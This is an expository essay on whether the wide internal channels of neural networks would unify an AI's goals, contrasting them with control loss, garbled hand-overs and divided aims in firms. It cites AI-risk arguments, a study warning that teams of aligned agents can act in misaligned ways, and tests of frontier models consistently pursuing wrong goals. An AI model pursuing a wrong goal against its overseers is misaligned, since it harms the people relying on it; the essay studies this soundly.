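# Internal communication bandwidth in neural networks and in human organizations

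## The bandwidth argument and the terms it needs

Internal communication bandwidth is the amount of information that the parts of a system can pass to one another in a given time. In a company or a state, the parts are people, teams and divisions, which pass information through reports, meetings and chains of command. In an artificial neural network (a program that acquires its abilities by adjusting up to billions of internal numbers during training), the parts are small units of calculation that pass lists of numbers to one another. People who study the risks of advanced AI compare the two because some of them expect a sufficiently capable AI system to pursue one consistent goal in everything it does. Others see no such consistency in large organizations, even though these can do things far beyond any single person.

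The parts of an organization can work against each other, even though competition should discourage it. A firm with this defect wastes money and should in time lose its customers to a rival without it. Yet a sales department on commission will promise delivery dates that the factory cannot meet, and ministries fight each other over budgets. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI risk, gives the example of an executive who passes up a gain for the company out of fear of personal legal liability. *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* (2019) attributes such trouble to people inside and outside the organization who have a stake in the outcome and distort what it believes, intends and does, and to the lack of any overriding rational control that could correct these distortions.

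According to the bandwidth argument, by contrast, an organization's divisions keep their own aims because people can tell each other so little, and so slowly. The parts of a neural network all read from and write to one wide shared channel, so they would not have that problem. The divided aims of companies and governments would then be a poor guide to the goals of AI.

### How corporations entered the AI debate

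The comparison is older than today's language models, and people have used it to support opposite conclusions. An early forum post, *The UFAI among us* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), treats corporations as artificial intelligences that already exist, with humans as components. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts organizations, together with their computers, as intelligences, partly because economists routinely model them as having preferences. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang applied the comparison to the AI industry in an essay excerpted on the discussion page *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017). He argued that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, it imagines unrestrained capitalism.

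In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace turned the comparison into an objection by substituting "corporation" for "AI" throughout the standard argument that advanced AI threatens human survival. Corporations are goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is useful. Nobody knows how to give them exactly human goals, and they can outdo individual humans and accumulate power. The argument therefore implies that corporations should make the future very bad. Grace grants that they cause real problems, but few people consider those problems an existential threat, so the argument proves too much. She lists possible answers to the objection: corporations consist of humans who can restrain them, or they are not smart enough, or they are not coherent enough. But anyone who gives one of these answers has to add it to the argument about AI and show that AI differs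 on that point. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that the governments of the United States and China are larger and more powerful than any company, so a fair test of Grace's comparison should include states.

Lack of coherence is the relevant exception here, and Sohl-Dickstein (2023) tried to measure it. He recruited 14 acquaintances with research backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 organisms, well-known people, human institutions and machine learning models. Without knowing his hypothesis, five raters ranked all 60 by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Within each category, including organizations, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein calls this the hot mess theory of intelligence, and concludes that building more capable AI is unlikely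 to lead to superhuman pursuit of a single wrong goal.

Sohl-Dickstein presents the survey as a pilot, and it records what a small group of similar people believe about coherence. The raters agreed well about intelligence and poorly about coherence. The poor agreement is not surprising, because the question combined how well one fixed objective explains an entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A ministry that pursued a stable aim incompetently would score well on consistency of goals and badly on avoiding self-sabotage. Sohl-Dickstein also concedes that people may find clever entities incoherent because they don't understand those entities' plans. The result therefore suggests how organizations look from outside but cannot explain why they look that way.

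Most published replies to the corporate comparison concern ability. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three categories of superintelligence, which are speed, collective and quality. Corporations come closest to the collective form. They can design a whole smartphone because people can divide the work among themselves, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. Arbital makes the same point with the board game Go. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have played as well as its strongest player, but not much better.

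Robert Miles explained the mechanism in one of his videos about AI safety. Suppose everyone in a group proposes an idea and the group keeps the best one. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 100 independent proposals is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is only about 3.2 above. Even this gain assumes that the group can recognize the best idea. Miles also pointed out that a company can do a lot of work in a week and still be slow to react.

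All of this could be true without settling anything about goals. A system may be slow and single-minded, or brilliant and divided.

### The argument in four premises

The closest thing to a published statement of the bandwidth argument is a line in Arbital's list of differences between corporations and a hypothetical AI that maximizes the number of paperclips. A company grows by hiring more people, who must communicate "across verbal barriers", whereas the AI might solve problems that require "one BIG brain using high internal bandwidth". The article links bandwidth to solving problems but does not derive unity of purpose from it. It separately notes that people in a firm do not always work toward the same goals, and it lists perfectly cooperative copies as another advantage of the AI.

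Other works contain other parts of the argument. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, contrasts human culture, which has to pass through low-bandwidth bottlenecks with lossy compression at one end and decompression at the other, with AI instances that could share what they learn directly. Its conclusion is about how fast AI cultures might develop. *What fully automated firms will look like* comes closer to addressing goals, in the special case of a firm run by copies of one AI manager. A commenter on a forum copy of Grace's essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* replied that AI has no such problems coordinating with itself, which states the conclusion without giving a mechanism.

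No one appears to have published these pieces as a single argument about goals, so the version below is a reconstruction. A "subunit" is any part of a larger system that does its own processing, such as a division of a firm or a group of units in a network.

1. The channels inside organizations are narrow and lossy.
2. That is why the subunits of organizations keep aims of their own.
3. The channels inside a trained neural network are not narrow in the relevant way.
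4. Where information flows freely between subunits, their goals unify.

Someone who accepts only the first three premises can conclude that organizations are divided for a reason that does not apply to networks, so their dividedness is weak evidence about AI. A network could still be divided for other reasons. Predicting that its goals will be unified also requires the last premise, which is the boldest of the four because removing one obstacle would have to be enough.

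### Bits, channels and bandwidth

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, since three such questions are enough to find it (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). A channel is anything that carries information from a sender to a receiver, such as a telephone line, a monthly report, or a wire on a chip. In this argument, "bandwidth" means how much information a channel can carry, per second or per use, though engineers sometimes use the word for a range of frequencies.

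Delay is separate from bandwidth. A ten-terabyte hard drive that takes two days to arrive by post delivers an average of over 460 million bits per second, about seven thousand times the 64 thousand of an ordinary digital telephone call. The two-day delay still makes it useless for a conversation. Organizations often have channels with high bandwidth and long delays, such as archives and shared folders. These hold far more than anyone could say in a meeting, but getting the information out can take longer than the time available to make a decision.

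Then there is loss, meaning whatever the sender put in and the receiver cannot get out. Information theory gives an exact account of the simplest case. Suppose a channel carries one binary digit at a time and flips each digit with probability *p*. The most information that can reliably get through per digit is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With no errors, the capacity C is one bit per digit. If the channel flips 11% of the digits at random, C falls to about half a bit, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong and the sender has to use much of the channel for redundancy. At 50%, the output is unrelated to the input and C is zero, even though the channel carries as many digits as before.

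A channel's nominal bandwidth is the most it could carry, counted from its physical or numerical size. Its effective bandwidth is the information that the receiving part can recover and use. Noise can make the effective bandwidth smaller than the nominal one, but so can the way the receiver handles the information. A director who receives a 200-page report and reads only the two-page summary has a channel with a large nominal bandwidth and a small effective one. So does a newcomer who reads every page without knowing what the abbreviations mean. Comparisons between people and computers often set the effective bandwidth of the human channel beside the nominal bandwidth of the machine's, which makes the machine look better than it should.

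### The parts of a transformer

The bandwidth argument mostly concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. Most of its vocabulary is based on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token position, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. The network's layers (96 in the 2020 model GPT-3) run in sequence, and each one reads from the stream, calculates something and adds the result back. A layer contains attention heads, which copy selected information from earlier token positions to the current one, and neurons, simple units that each respond to some pattern in the numbers at a single position.

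In the unfinished sentence "The key to the cabinets", the next word should be "is", not "are". At the last position, the stream starts with numbers that represent "cabinets". An attention head in an early layer might copy from the position of "key" the information that the subject is singular. Neurons in a later layer might respond to the combination of a singular subject and an upcoming verb, and add numbers that make "is" more likely. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at that position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks a likely one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. It produces one token, which the program adds to the text before the next pass begins.

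Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. It has hundreds of numbers per token position in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. With 10,000 numbers at 16 bits each, the nominal bandwidth is 160,000 bits per position each time a layer reads the stream, which is more than a typical office memo contains. The effective bandwidth depends on how much of this a later layer can extract, which is harder to establish, partly because networks store many items in overlapping form (superposition).

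### Shared information and shared goals

The step from bandwidth to goals misses the distinction between integration of information and unification of goals, which is obvious in everyday life. Information is integrated to the degree that information in one subunit can affect what the others do. Goals are unified to the degree that the subunits' influences on action serve one consistent set of aims.

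Integration and a shared aim can exist separately. A separated couple may tell each other everything about their child's week, keep a joint calendar and rearrange their days around it, and still want different schools. They are well integrated, and the more they learn about each other's plans, the better each can argue. Neighbours piling sandbags at opposite ends of a town during a flood, with the phones down, all want to keep the water out, but they will waste sandbags and leave a gap somewhere because none of them knows what the others are doing.

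In a company the two are easy to confuse, because wages can make people act on aims they do not hold. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of AI agents, notes that founders choose cofounders who share their vision but are generally happy to hire stock clerks who do not. The firm limits what the clerk may do and pays for the work, so the clerk's influence on the firm's actions serves the firm, whatever the clerk privately wants. Goals in the sense defined above can therefore be fairly unified in a firm full of people who care about other things, but only as long as the pay and limits remain in place.

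Shard theory applies a similar picture to a single mind. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), which summarizes posts by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, describes a shard as an influence on decisions, built up by past rewards and active in certain contexts. For example, someone who feels good when a friend smiles becomes more likely to repeat the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the thought of telling a joke. Over time, they acquire a "friendship shard" that influences their choices when friends are around.

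The theory matters to the bandwidth argument because its proponents extend it to artificial networks. According to *Shard Theory*, an overview of the idea, the shards in a large network could be sophisticated enough for an observer to model them as negotiating with one another. Negotiating parties exchange information, but the theory doesn't require them to end up wanting the same thing. When Pope appeared on the podcast AXRP (2023), the host introduced the issue as a choice between "ruthless coherent utility optimization" and a mishmash of desires that switch on in different contexts. Shard theory leans towards the second view, even for systems with very high internal bandwidth.

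### What evidence would bear on each premise

The easiest of the four claims to check is that channels in organizations are narrow and lossy. The relevant evidence is how much of an instruction survives as it passes down a hierarchy (economists call the shortfall "control loss"), how much of what staff know reaches decision-makers, and how long each takes. *The UFAI among us* asserts that companies are good at passing information down and poor at passing it up, but offers no data. If the assertion is right, a single figure for an organization's bandwidth would be misleading, because directors could easily announce a goal but be unable to find out what is being done about it.

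A narrow channel may also be less of a handicap than it seems. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by Neil Lawrence that the human communication bottleneck forces people to build rich internal models of the world and of each other. Two people with good models need few words to communicate. For example, an engineer who knows the project can act for a month on the message "Stop the launch."

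The bandwidth argument claims that poor communication causes a company's divisions to pursue separate aims. Yet a goal can be short, and every salesperson knows that the company wants to make money, so divisions that still diverge are unlikely to do so because nobody told them the goal. A defender of the argument can reasonably answer that the hard part is working out what the goal implies for one factory in one week. That takes knowledge scattered over hundreds of people, and a division that doesn't receive it falls back on its own targets. If so, the aims of divisions should converge when communication becomes easier and nothing else changes. If they converge only when pay, ownership or promotion rules change, then differing interests are the main cause of the divergence, and bandwidth is a minor one. *The UFAI among us* suggests another rival cause, which is that a company cannot change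 the values of its human members at will, or even bring them into line with its own. Training does rewrite the internals of a network, so on that account networks could be more unified than firms for reasons unrelated to bandwidth.

Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a thousand people form 499,500, so if the bandwidth argument is right, larger organizations should be less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein's raters gave lower coherence ratings to the organizations that others ranked as smarter. If those organizations were also larger, the result fits the bandwidth argument, but it fits the rival causes just as well, because a larger organization also contains more interests.

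A neural network's internal channel is wide in the relevant sense only if the parts that influence an action can recover, before the action, what other parts have represented about its consequences and about competing aims. Counting the numbers in the residual stream does not establish this. Researchers would have to show that later layers use what earlier layers wrote, that interference between overlapping items does not destroy it, and that enough layers remain in the forward pass to combine it. Evidence that trained networks split into groups of neurons that exchange little information with each other would count against the premise, however wide the residual stream is.

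Testing the claim that free flow of information unifies goals requires cases in which information is plentiful and the pressures on goals vary independently of it. Genewein and colleagues inadvertently show that the question is open by describing two possible futures that start from the same advantages in bandwidth, one with nearly uniform AI collectives that cooperate extremely closely internally and another with highly diverse systems that organize through something like a market. Teams of AI agents provide a partial test. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied groups whose members had each been through alignment training, and warn that such a group can still act in misaligned ways. These agents communicate by exchanging messages, though, so a defender of the claim can attribute the misalignment to the limits of that channel.

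Single networks are the better test because they have the wide channel that the argument is about. The AI company Anthropic has tested Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis, previously examined through an opinion survey, by measuring whether frontier models that fail on harder tasks look as if they are consistently pursuing a wrong goal or acting inconsistently and undermining themselves. Consistent failures would fit the bandwidth argument, though training towards one objective could also produce them. Inconsistent failures would mean that either the channel is narrower than it looks or a wide channel is not enough to make a network consistent.

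## How organizations pass information and what they lose

Suppose an operator in a water pump factory notices that the rubber seals on line 3 leak when the hall gets hot. The shift supervisor writes "some seal failures, line 3" in the weekly log, leaving out the heat. The plant manager reads this log along with a dozen others, remembers that line 3 had trouble with some part, and tells the regional office that quality is within tolerance. Head office sees a green square on a chart, with no mention of the leaking seals.

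Meanwhile, the directors want 10% more pumps for the summer, as long as quality does not suffer. The regional office turns this into a quota and adds an early deadline to be safe. The plant manager passes on the quota and the deadline, and the operator hears that line 3 has to run faster in July. Nobody has lied or disobeyed, but the condition about quality never reached the operator, and the firm is about to make leaking pumps faster.

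*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) divides such hand-overs into four steps, in which one person formulates a message and sends it, and another receives it and remembers it before formulating it again for the next person. At any step, people can lose a detail (the heat), add one (the deadline) or change one ("leaks when hot" became "trouble with some part"). Errors going up and errors coming down make each other worse, because directors who have never heard about the heat give a worse order and don't know to ask about it. The economist Kenneth Boulding remarked in 1966 that the heads of large, authoritarian organizations are especially likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

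### Williamson's arithmetic

The economist Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, described this loss with one number per hand-over. He defined control as the fraction α of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. An organization with n levels, counting the top manager and the workers, has n − 1 hand-overs between top and bottom. If α is the same at each of them, and nobody lower down restores what someone higher up has lost, the fractions multiply. The share of the top manager's intentions that survives is

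A = α^(n−1),

and the control loss is 1 − A. If every manager has s subordinates, the number of hand-overs needed to reach N workers is n − 1 = log_s N.

Suppose a firm has 100,000 workers and each subordinate carries out 90% of what the superior intended. With ten subordinates per manager, there are five hand-overs (10⁵ = 100,000), so about 59% of the directors' intentions are carried out (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). With five subordinates per manager, there are about 7.15 hand-overs, and the share falls to about 47%.

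The comparison overstates the advantage of wide spans because it assumes that α is the same for every span. A manager with five subordinates has twice as much time for each of them as a manager with ten, and probably gets more across. The firm with narrow spans would catch up if its managers got about 93% across instead of 90%, though it would need about 25,000 managers, compared with 11,111 at the other firm. Which firm loses less depends on how quickly α falls as managers take on more people. The best span may also differ between levels. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, which models the trade-off between managers' wages and losses from slow decisions, concludes that spans should generally widen towards the bottom.

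Williamson gave two reasons why growth weakens control, and neither requires anyone to be selfish. An extra level means an extra hand-over in each direction. And a top manager who was already fully occupied can only take in facts about a new department by giving up some detail about the old ones. The loss would therefore occur even if every subordinate wanted exactly what the superior wanted, and differing aims would make it worse. (Whether it also causes aims to differ is a separate question.)

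He then used the formula to explain why firms stop growing. Each added level multiplies the number of workers by s, but multiplies useful output only by αs. If m is what a worker's output would be worth under perfect control, after materials, w is a worker's wage, and managers at each level earn β times as much as the people just below them, then

profit ≈ m(αs)^(n−1) − w·sⁿ/(s − β).

The wage bill grows faster than the output, so profit peaks at some number of levels and then falls.

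The position of that peak is extremely sensitive to α. Suppose s = 10, β = 1.5 and a worker's wage is half m. With α = 0.9, the most profitable firm has about 39,000 workers. With α = 0.95, it has about eight billion, roughly the world's population. The model therefore shows how lost information could limit the size of firms, but it can't reliably predict that size unless someone measures α very precisely.

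### Messages in chains of people

Williamson's evidence that hand-overs garble messages came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who published experiments on "serial reproduction" in 1920 and 1932. One person retold a passage to a second, who retold it to a third, and so on. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some conclusions were reversed. The participants often believed they had passed on everything important. In a version with drawings, each person redrew the previous person's sketch, and after 18 people an owl had become a recognizable cat.

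*Bartlett revisited* (Roediger and colleagues, 2014) separates the effect of passing information between people from ordinary forgetting. The experiment used lists of related words that often lead people to recall a word that wasn't on the list. For example, many people remember "sleep" from a list with "bed", "rest" and "tired". The number of correct words stayed constant when the same person recalled a list several times, but fell markedly when the list passed from person to person. Recall of the false words was steady in both conditions, so they made up a growing share of what the chain passed on.

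The false words survived because people expected them, and other chain experiments show the same drift. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* summarizes several, including one in which people passed on a mathematical relationship between two quantities. Whatever relationship the first person saw, the chains moved towards forms that people find natural, such as a straight rising line. Similarly, a report that everything is normal will probably get through to head office, since everyone along the way expects it. An unexpected report, like the one about the seals, is less likely to get through, even though unexpected messages carry the most bits.

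It is less clear how far this applies to firms. A supervisor can forward a photograph of the leaking seal or go back and ask the operator what happened, and could lose their job if the pumps fail. In *Misremembering Bartlett*, Ost and Costall also object to the popular idea that Bartlett thought remembering could never be accurate. The experiments make it plausible that longer chains lose more, but they do not provide a value of α for a company. Such a value is hard to obtain even in the laboratory. For *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, coders tried to classify the details that participants had added or replaced while passing on a story, but their agreement stayed below 60%.

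### A test on 784 firms

Canbäck (2002), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, looked for such losses in the 784 largest manufacturing firms in the United States. He could not observe distorted messages, so he counted levels of hierarchy instead, which he was able to do for 386 of the firms. These firms had 7.9 levels on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and none had more than ten. Firms with more employees had more levels, as Williamson's formula implies.

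However, the number of levels explained less than 2% of the differences between firms in growth or profitability. Firms with more levels grew slightly more slowly, but when Canbäck also accounted for other bureaucratic problems, such as entrenched leadership, the relationship reversed and was small enough to be due to chance. He called the result inconclusive.

A later paper on the same 784 firms, Canbäck, Samouel and Price's *Strategy and Structure in Interaction*, lists the harm from distorted communication as confirmed. Its statistical model treats the number of levels as one of four indicators of a single underlying variable, "diseconomies of scale", which is associated with slower growth. But this variable mostly reflects the firm's age and its leaders' tenure. The number of levels contributes rather little to it, so the result is weak evidence about communication in particular.

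Canbäck's original result is not strong evidence against Williamson either. Counting levels gives the number of hand-overs but not the loss at each one, and the firms had too similar a number of levels for a clear test. If α were 0.9 everywhere, a firm with one standard deviation more levels than average would keep about 44% of its directors' intentions, and one with a standard deviation fewer would keep 53%. Better products or a lucky year could easily hide that difference. Firms that communicated very badly may also have shrunk or failed before 1998, the year of the data.

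A clear effect of hierarchy would have been ambiguous too, because self-interest can cause such an effect without any garbling. In *Organizational diseconomies of scale*, McAfee and McMillan (1990) derive losses from self-interest alone that depend on the length of the hierarchy. In their model, subordinates profit from knowing things that their superiors do not, and the firm becomes less efficient when it tries to recover some of that profit. A tall firm could therefore perform badly because a plant manager hides spare capacity or because the manager misremembers the report about line 3.

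### Can supervision prevent the loss?

Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring can keep errors from building up, so an organization could grow forever without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn replied that this would require a copy to be more faithful than its original, which no amount of monitoring can achieve.

The reply is right about a chain in which each person has only the previous person's version. But a director who visits line 3 in July can see the leaking seals and correct several people's errors at once. Williamson's formula leaves out such visits and the many other channels that bypass the chain in real organizations. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations*, a simulation study of hierarchies with 3 to 11 levels, examines a second parallel hierarchy, mentoring, and closer ties between managers and their subordinates. Marris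 and Mueller still seem to have gone too far, because visits take time and a director can visit only a few of 11,111 managers.

Marris and Mueller also assumed that errors add up linearly, while their critics insist that errors compound, since a hand-over can only spoil what is still intact. The critics' reasoning is better for a simple chain, but the choice makes little difference. At a 10% loss per hand-over, five hand-overs lose 50% if the errors add and 41% if they compound, so Marris and Mueller's assumption is the more pessimistic one.

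Calvo and Wellisz (1978) raise a different objection, about effort, in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*. They argue that the height of the hierarchy does not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when they are being monitored. Employees and their supervisors then have to work all the time, because either could be checked at any moment, so slack does not accumulate down the hierarchy. If employees know when the checks will come, they can relax in between, and the hierarchy's height may again limit the firm's size.

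Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn answer that this result needs bold extra assumptions, and they credit *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Camacho and White, 1981) with refuting it mathematically. But *On Control Losses in Hierarchies*, a 1996 survey of the economic literature, notes that models containing only supervision can easily show no loss of control as a firm grows. A simpler reply is that surprise inspections make people work harder without making them understand better, so the operator on line 3 may work hard all day and still be following the wrong order.

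Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated a superior whose subordinate is completely honest and obedient. The quality of the superior's orders and requests for information is limited by what she already knows. Each message is randomly garbled to some degree, and the answers to her requests determine how good her next orders and requests will be. In eight of ten runs, control stayed high for a while, then collapsed permanently at an unpredictable moment within 100 rounds of decisions. The other two runs collapsed when the simulation continued for longer.

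From this they conjecture that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable. That conjecture depends heavily on how the model relates the quality of a subordinate's answer to the quality of the request. In an earlier version the two were proportional, and no collapse occurred. Collapse appeared only after they raised that relationship to the power of 1.2, on the grounds that people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them. They acknowledge that the model proves nothing. It does identify the plausible danger that a superior can become too ignorant to ask the questions that would reveal the ignorance.

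### What a manager can take in

Even a clear message takes time to absorb. Christophe Coupé and three colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech carries about 39 bits a second (CNRS, *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*). They used recordings of 170 adults reading texts aloud in their native languages, 17 in all (*Natural History*). The average syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits, depending on the language. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable talk faster, so the information rates per second are nearly equal. The standard deviation is about 5 bits a second (PPC Land, *Study reveals all languages share similar information speed despite differences*).

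The figure measures how hard the syllables are to guess, not how much the listener understands or remembers. In that respect it is closer to the nominal bandwidth of speech than to its effective bandwidth. Tone of voice and gestures convey some additional information. In *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech*, a comparison in English, French and Spanish, people speaking a second language conveyed substantially less per second.

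At 39 bits a second, an hour of speech carries about 140,000 bits, somewhat less than the nominal 160,000 that one layer of a large transformer reads at a single token position. For a manager, the more important comparison is with the number of people who have something to report. If the head of the firm with 100,000 workers did nothing but listen for 40 hours a week, each worker would get 1.4 seconds a week, or about 56 bits, which is enough for nine or ten syllables. Reading is faster, but not nearly fast enough to make summaries unnecessary.

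A summary saves its reader time, but someone else has to spend time preparing it. Roy Radner studied this trade-off in 1993 by treating employees as processors that each need a fixed time to read a message, and Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, explain the results. Suppose eight branches each send in a sales figure and the firm needs the total. One clerk who reads one figure a minute takes eight minutes. Four clerks, Ann, Bob, Carla and Dan, can read two figures each in two minutes. In the third minute, Ann reads Bob's subtotal while Carla reads Dan's. In the fourth, Ann reads Carla's subtotal and has the total.

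The firm gets its total in half the time, but the clerks read 11 items instead of 8, because they also read three reports from colleagues. Hiring four more clerks would not make the work faster, because even if everyone started with a single figure, combining the subtotals would take three more minutes. The arrangement is less tidy than a normal organization chart, since Ann is at the top but reads raw figures and takes a report directly from Bob, who has nobody under him. Radner found that the fastest hierarchies have both features, because these keep people at the top busy while they wait for reports from below.

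Sales figures are easy to combine because the firm wants only the total. A report like "leaks when hot" can't be added to the week's other reports in the same way, so someone has to decide what to leave out.

Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, added the possibility that people who specialize in one type of information absorb it faster with practice. If this saves more time than they spend reporting to each other, it is efficient for several of them to work together in a firm. The best networks are centralized, and people delegate to subordinates only when they have too much to handle themselves. On this account, the hierarchy exists because attention is scarce, and if a firm abolished its middle managers to avoid garbling, someone else would have to read what those managers had read.

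When conditions keep changing, delay itself does harm, and a rough summary of the current situation may be more useful than a perfect one of last month's. Garicano and Prat describe models by Timothy van Zandt in which a firm has to reallocate its resources every period, using reports that go out of date while people are still combining them. In such models, firms in turbulent markets naturally have fewer levels.

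### Why outsiders misread a department's language

Specialists also save time by inventing words, but these words make it harder to talk to anyone else. *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2006) shows this with a simple model in which a salesperson hears a customer's problem and describes it to an engineer. They can learn only a limited number of words, so some words have to cover several problems. The broader the word, the longer the engineer has to search for the actual problem. The best vocabulary therefore has precise words for common problems and vague words for rare ones.

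Suppose there are three faults and only two words for them, and the length of a search equals the number of faults the word covers. In department X, the third fault accounts for 80% of cases and the other two for 10% each. The department gives the third fault its own word and uses the other word for both rare faults, so its average search length is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. In department Y, the first fault accounts for 80% of cases and the other two for 10% each. If Y has to use X's code, its average is 1.9, because the vague word now covers nine cases out of ten. With its own code, Y would also average 1.2, but each department would have to learn new words to understand the other.

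Misunderstandings of this kind can kill people. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over the no-fly zone in Iraq, killing everyone on board. The two services had the same enemy, but Crémer and colleagues recount that they used the same words differently. "Aircraft" included helicopters for the Air Force but not for Army pilots. "Area of responsibility" meant the area outside northern Iraq to the Army and the area inside it to the Air Force. The helicopters were also using the wrong settings for the electronic signals that identify friendly aircraft, because the services interpreted the rules for those signals differently. More radio capacity would not have corrected any of these errors, since each side could receive the other's words perfectly and still misread them.

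Departments can adopt a common language, or keep their own and send messages through a superior who translates. In the model of Crémer and colleagues, a compromise in which equally skilled groups speak related dialects is never the best choice. A common language makes direct cooperation easier, but its words fit each department's usual problems less well. A common language tends to work better when the departments face similar problems or have a lot to gain from working together.

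At the Broad Institute, a genomics research center in Massachusetts, molecular biologists, engineers and software staff communicated well within their own groups but could not understand each other. In 2002 and 2003, the institute chose concepts from statistical process control, such as process risk and variability, as a common language and taught them to all three groups. It then reorganized large projects around mixed teams. Coordination improved and took less of managers' time.

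## Why limited communication leaves divisions semi-autonomous

A century ago, an ambassador in a distant country could make decisions as serious as war and peace, because asking the government at home took too long. Today the ministry can phone, so ambassadors rarely make major decisions. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) uses this example to introduce a study of the effects of easier communication on firms.

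Before the telephone, ambassadors had local discretion, which means they decided on the spot because nobody else had the information in time. An ambassador who quietly avoided every quarrel to keep a comfortable post, whatever the government wanted, would have had a separate aim. A telephone line removes most of the need for local discretion but doesn't change the wish for a comfortable post, although the ministry may find out about that wish sooner.

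The second premise of the bandwidth argument is that narrow channels cause separate aims. But the losses described so far mostly concern local discretion and its mistakes, which, as Williamson saw, occur even when everyone has the same aims.

### Shared aims and separate knowledge

Team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s onwards, deals with organizations whose members all want the same thing. In the version that Garicano and Prat set out, x is the state of the world, such as what customers want this year. Member i sees only a signal yᵢ = hᵢ(x), and chooses an action by a decision rule aᵢ = rᵢ(yᵢ). Everyone has the same payoff,

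ω(x, a₁, …, aₙ),

and the team picks the rules that make its expected value as high as possible, given what each member can know.

Suppose a pump maker has a northern and a southern division, and each chooses the thickness of its own casings. Each year, each region's customers want casings either 3 mm thicker or 3 mm thinner than standard, with equal probability and independently of the other region. If a division's casings differ from what its customers want, it loses the square of the gap in millimeters, in thousands of dollars, so a 2 mm gap costs $4,000. The firm also loses money by the same formula when the two divisions' casings differ in thickness from each other, because the divisions can share fewer tools. Both managers want to minimize the total loss.

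If both managers know what both regions want, they lose nothing in years when the customers agree. When the customers disagree, the best compromise is to make the casings 1 mm thicker in one region and 1 mm thinner in the other. Each division then misses by 2 mm and the casings differ by 2 mm, for a loss of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. The average loss over all years is 6.

If the managers cannot talk, each knows only that the other's casing is as likely to be thick as thin, and the best rule is to go halfway, to 1.5 mm. In years of agreement, both divisions needlessly miss by 1.5 mm, for a loss of 4.5. In years of disagreement, their casings differ by 3 mm, and the loss is 2.25 + 2.25 + 9 = 13.5. The average loss rises to 9, even though both managers are perfectly loyal. One bit from each manager ("thicker" or "thinner") would eliminate the whole increase. If arranging that exchange cost more than $3,000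 a year, the firm would do better without it.

Now suppose each manager cares only about their own division's losses, and the accountants charge each division half of the tool cost. When the customers disagree and both managers know it, each makes casings 1.5 mm away from the standard. Two loyal managers who cannot talk make the same casings, so someone who watched the firm only in such a year could not tell selfishness from ignorance. When the customers agree, the selfish, informed managers both go the full 3 mm, while the loyal, uninformed ones still go only 1.5 mm.

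The average yearly loss, in thousands of dollars, is as follows.

| What each manager tries to reduce | Managers know only their own customers | Managers know both regions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole firm's losses | 9 | 6 |
| Their own division's losses, including half the tool cost | 10 | 6.75 |
| Their own customers' dissatisfaction, with head office paying for the tools | 18 | 18 |

In the second case, information matters much more than selfishness, because the accounts charge each manager for much of the harm a mismatch does. In the third, each manager gives the customers what they want, and more communication doesn't help. Charging the divisions for their tools would cut the loss from 18 to 10 without any communication. The effect of a wider channel therefore depends heavily on which costs the firm charges to its managers.

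Garicano and Prat point out that better information can never lower a team's expected payoff, since a member can always ignore it. When aims differ, this is not always true, and people may not tell each other the truth. In the casing example the managers would be truthful, because a manager whose customers want thick casings gains if the other division makes thick ones too. If there were many possible thicknesses instead of two, the same manager would be tempted to exaggerate.

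### Where the boundaries between divisions run

Firms choose, within limits, which of their parts can communicate easily. Crémer (1980), in *A Partial Theory of the Optimal Organization of a Bureaucracy*, treats this as a choice of how to group related functions. As Garicano and Prat explain the model, a firm consists of many basic units that supply goods and services, and each unit learns of disturbances to its own costs. Units in the same division can adjust their deliveries to each other after the disturbances occur, but deliveries between divisions must be fixed beforehand. The best grouping minimizes the variance of transfers between divisions.

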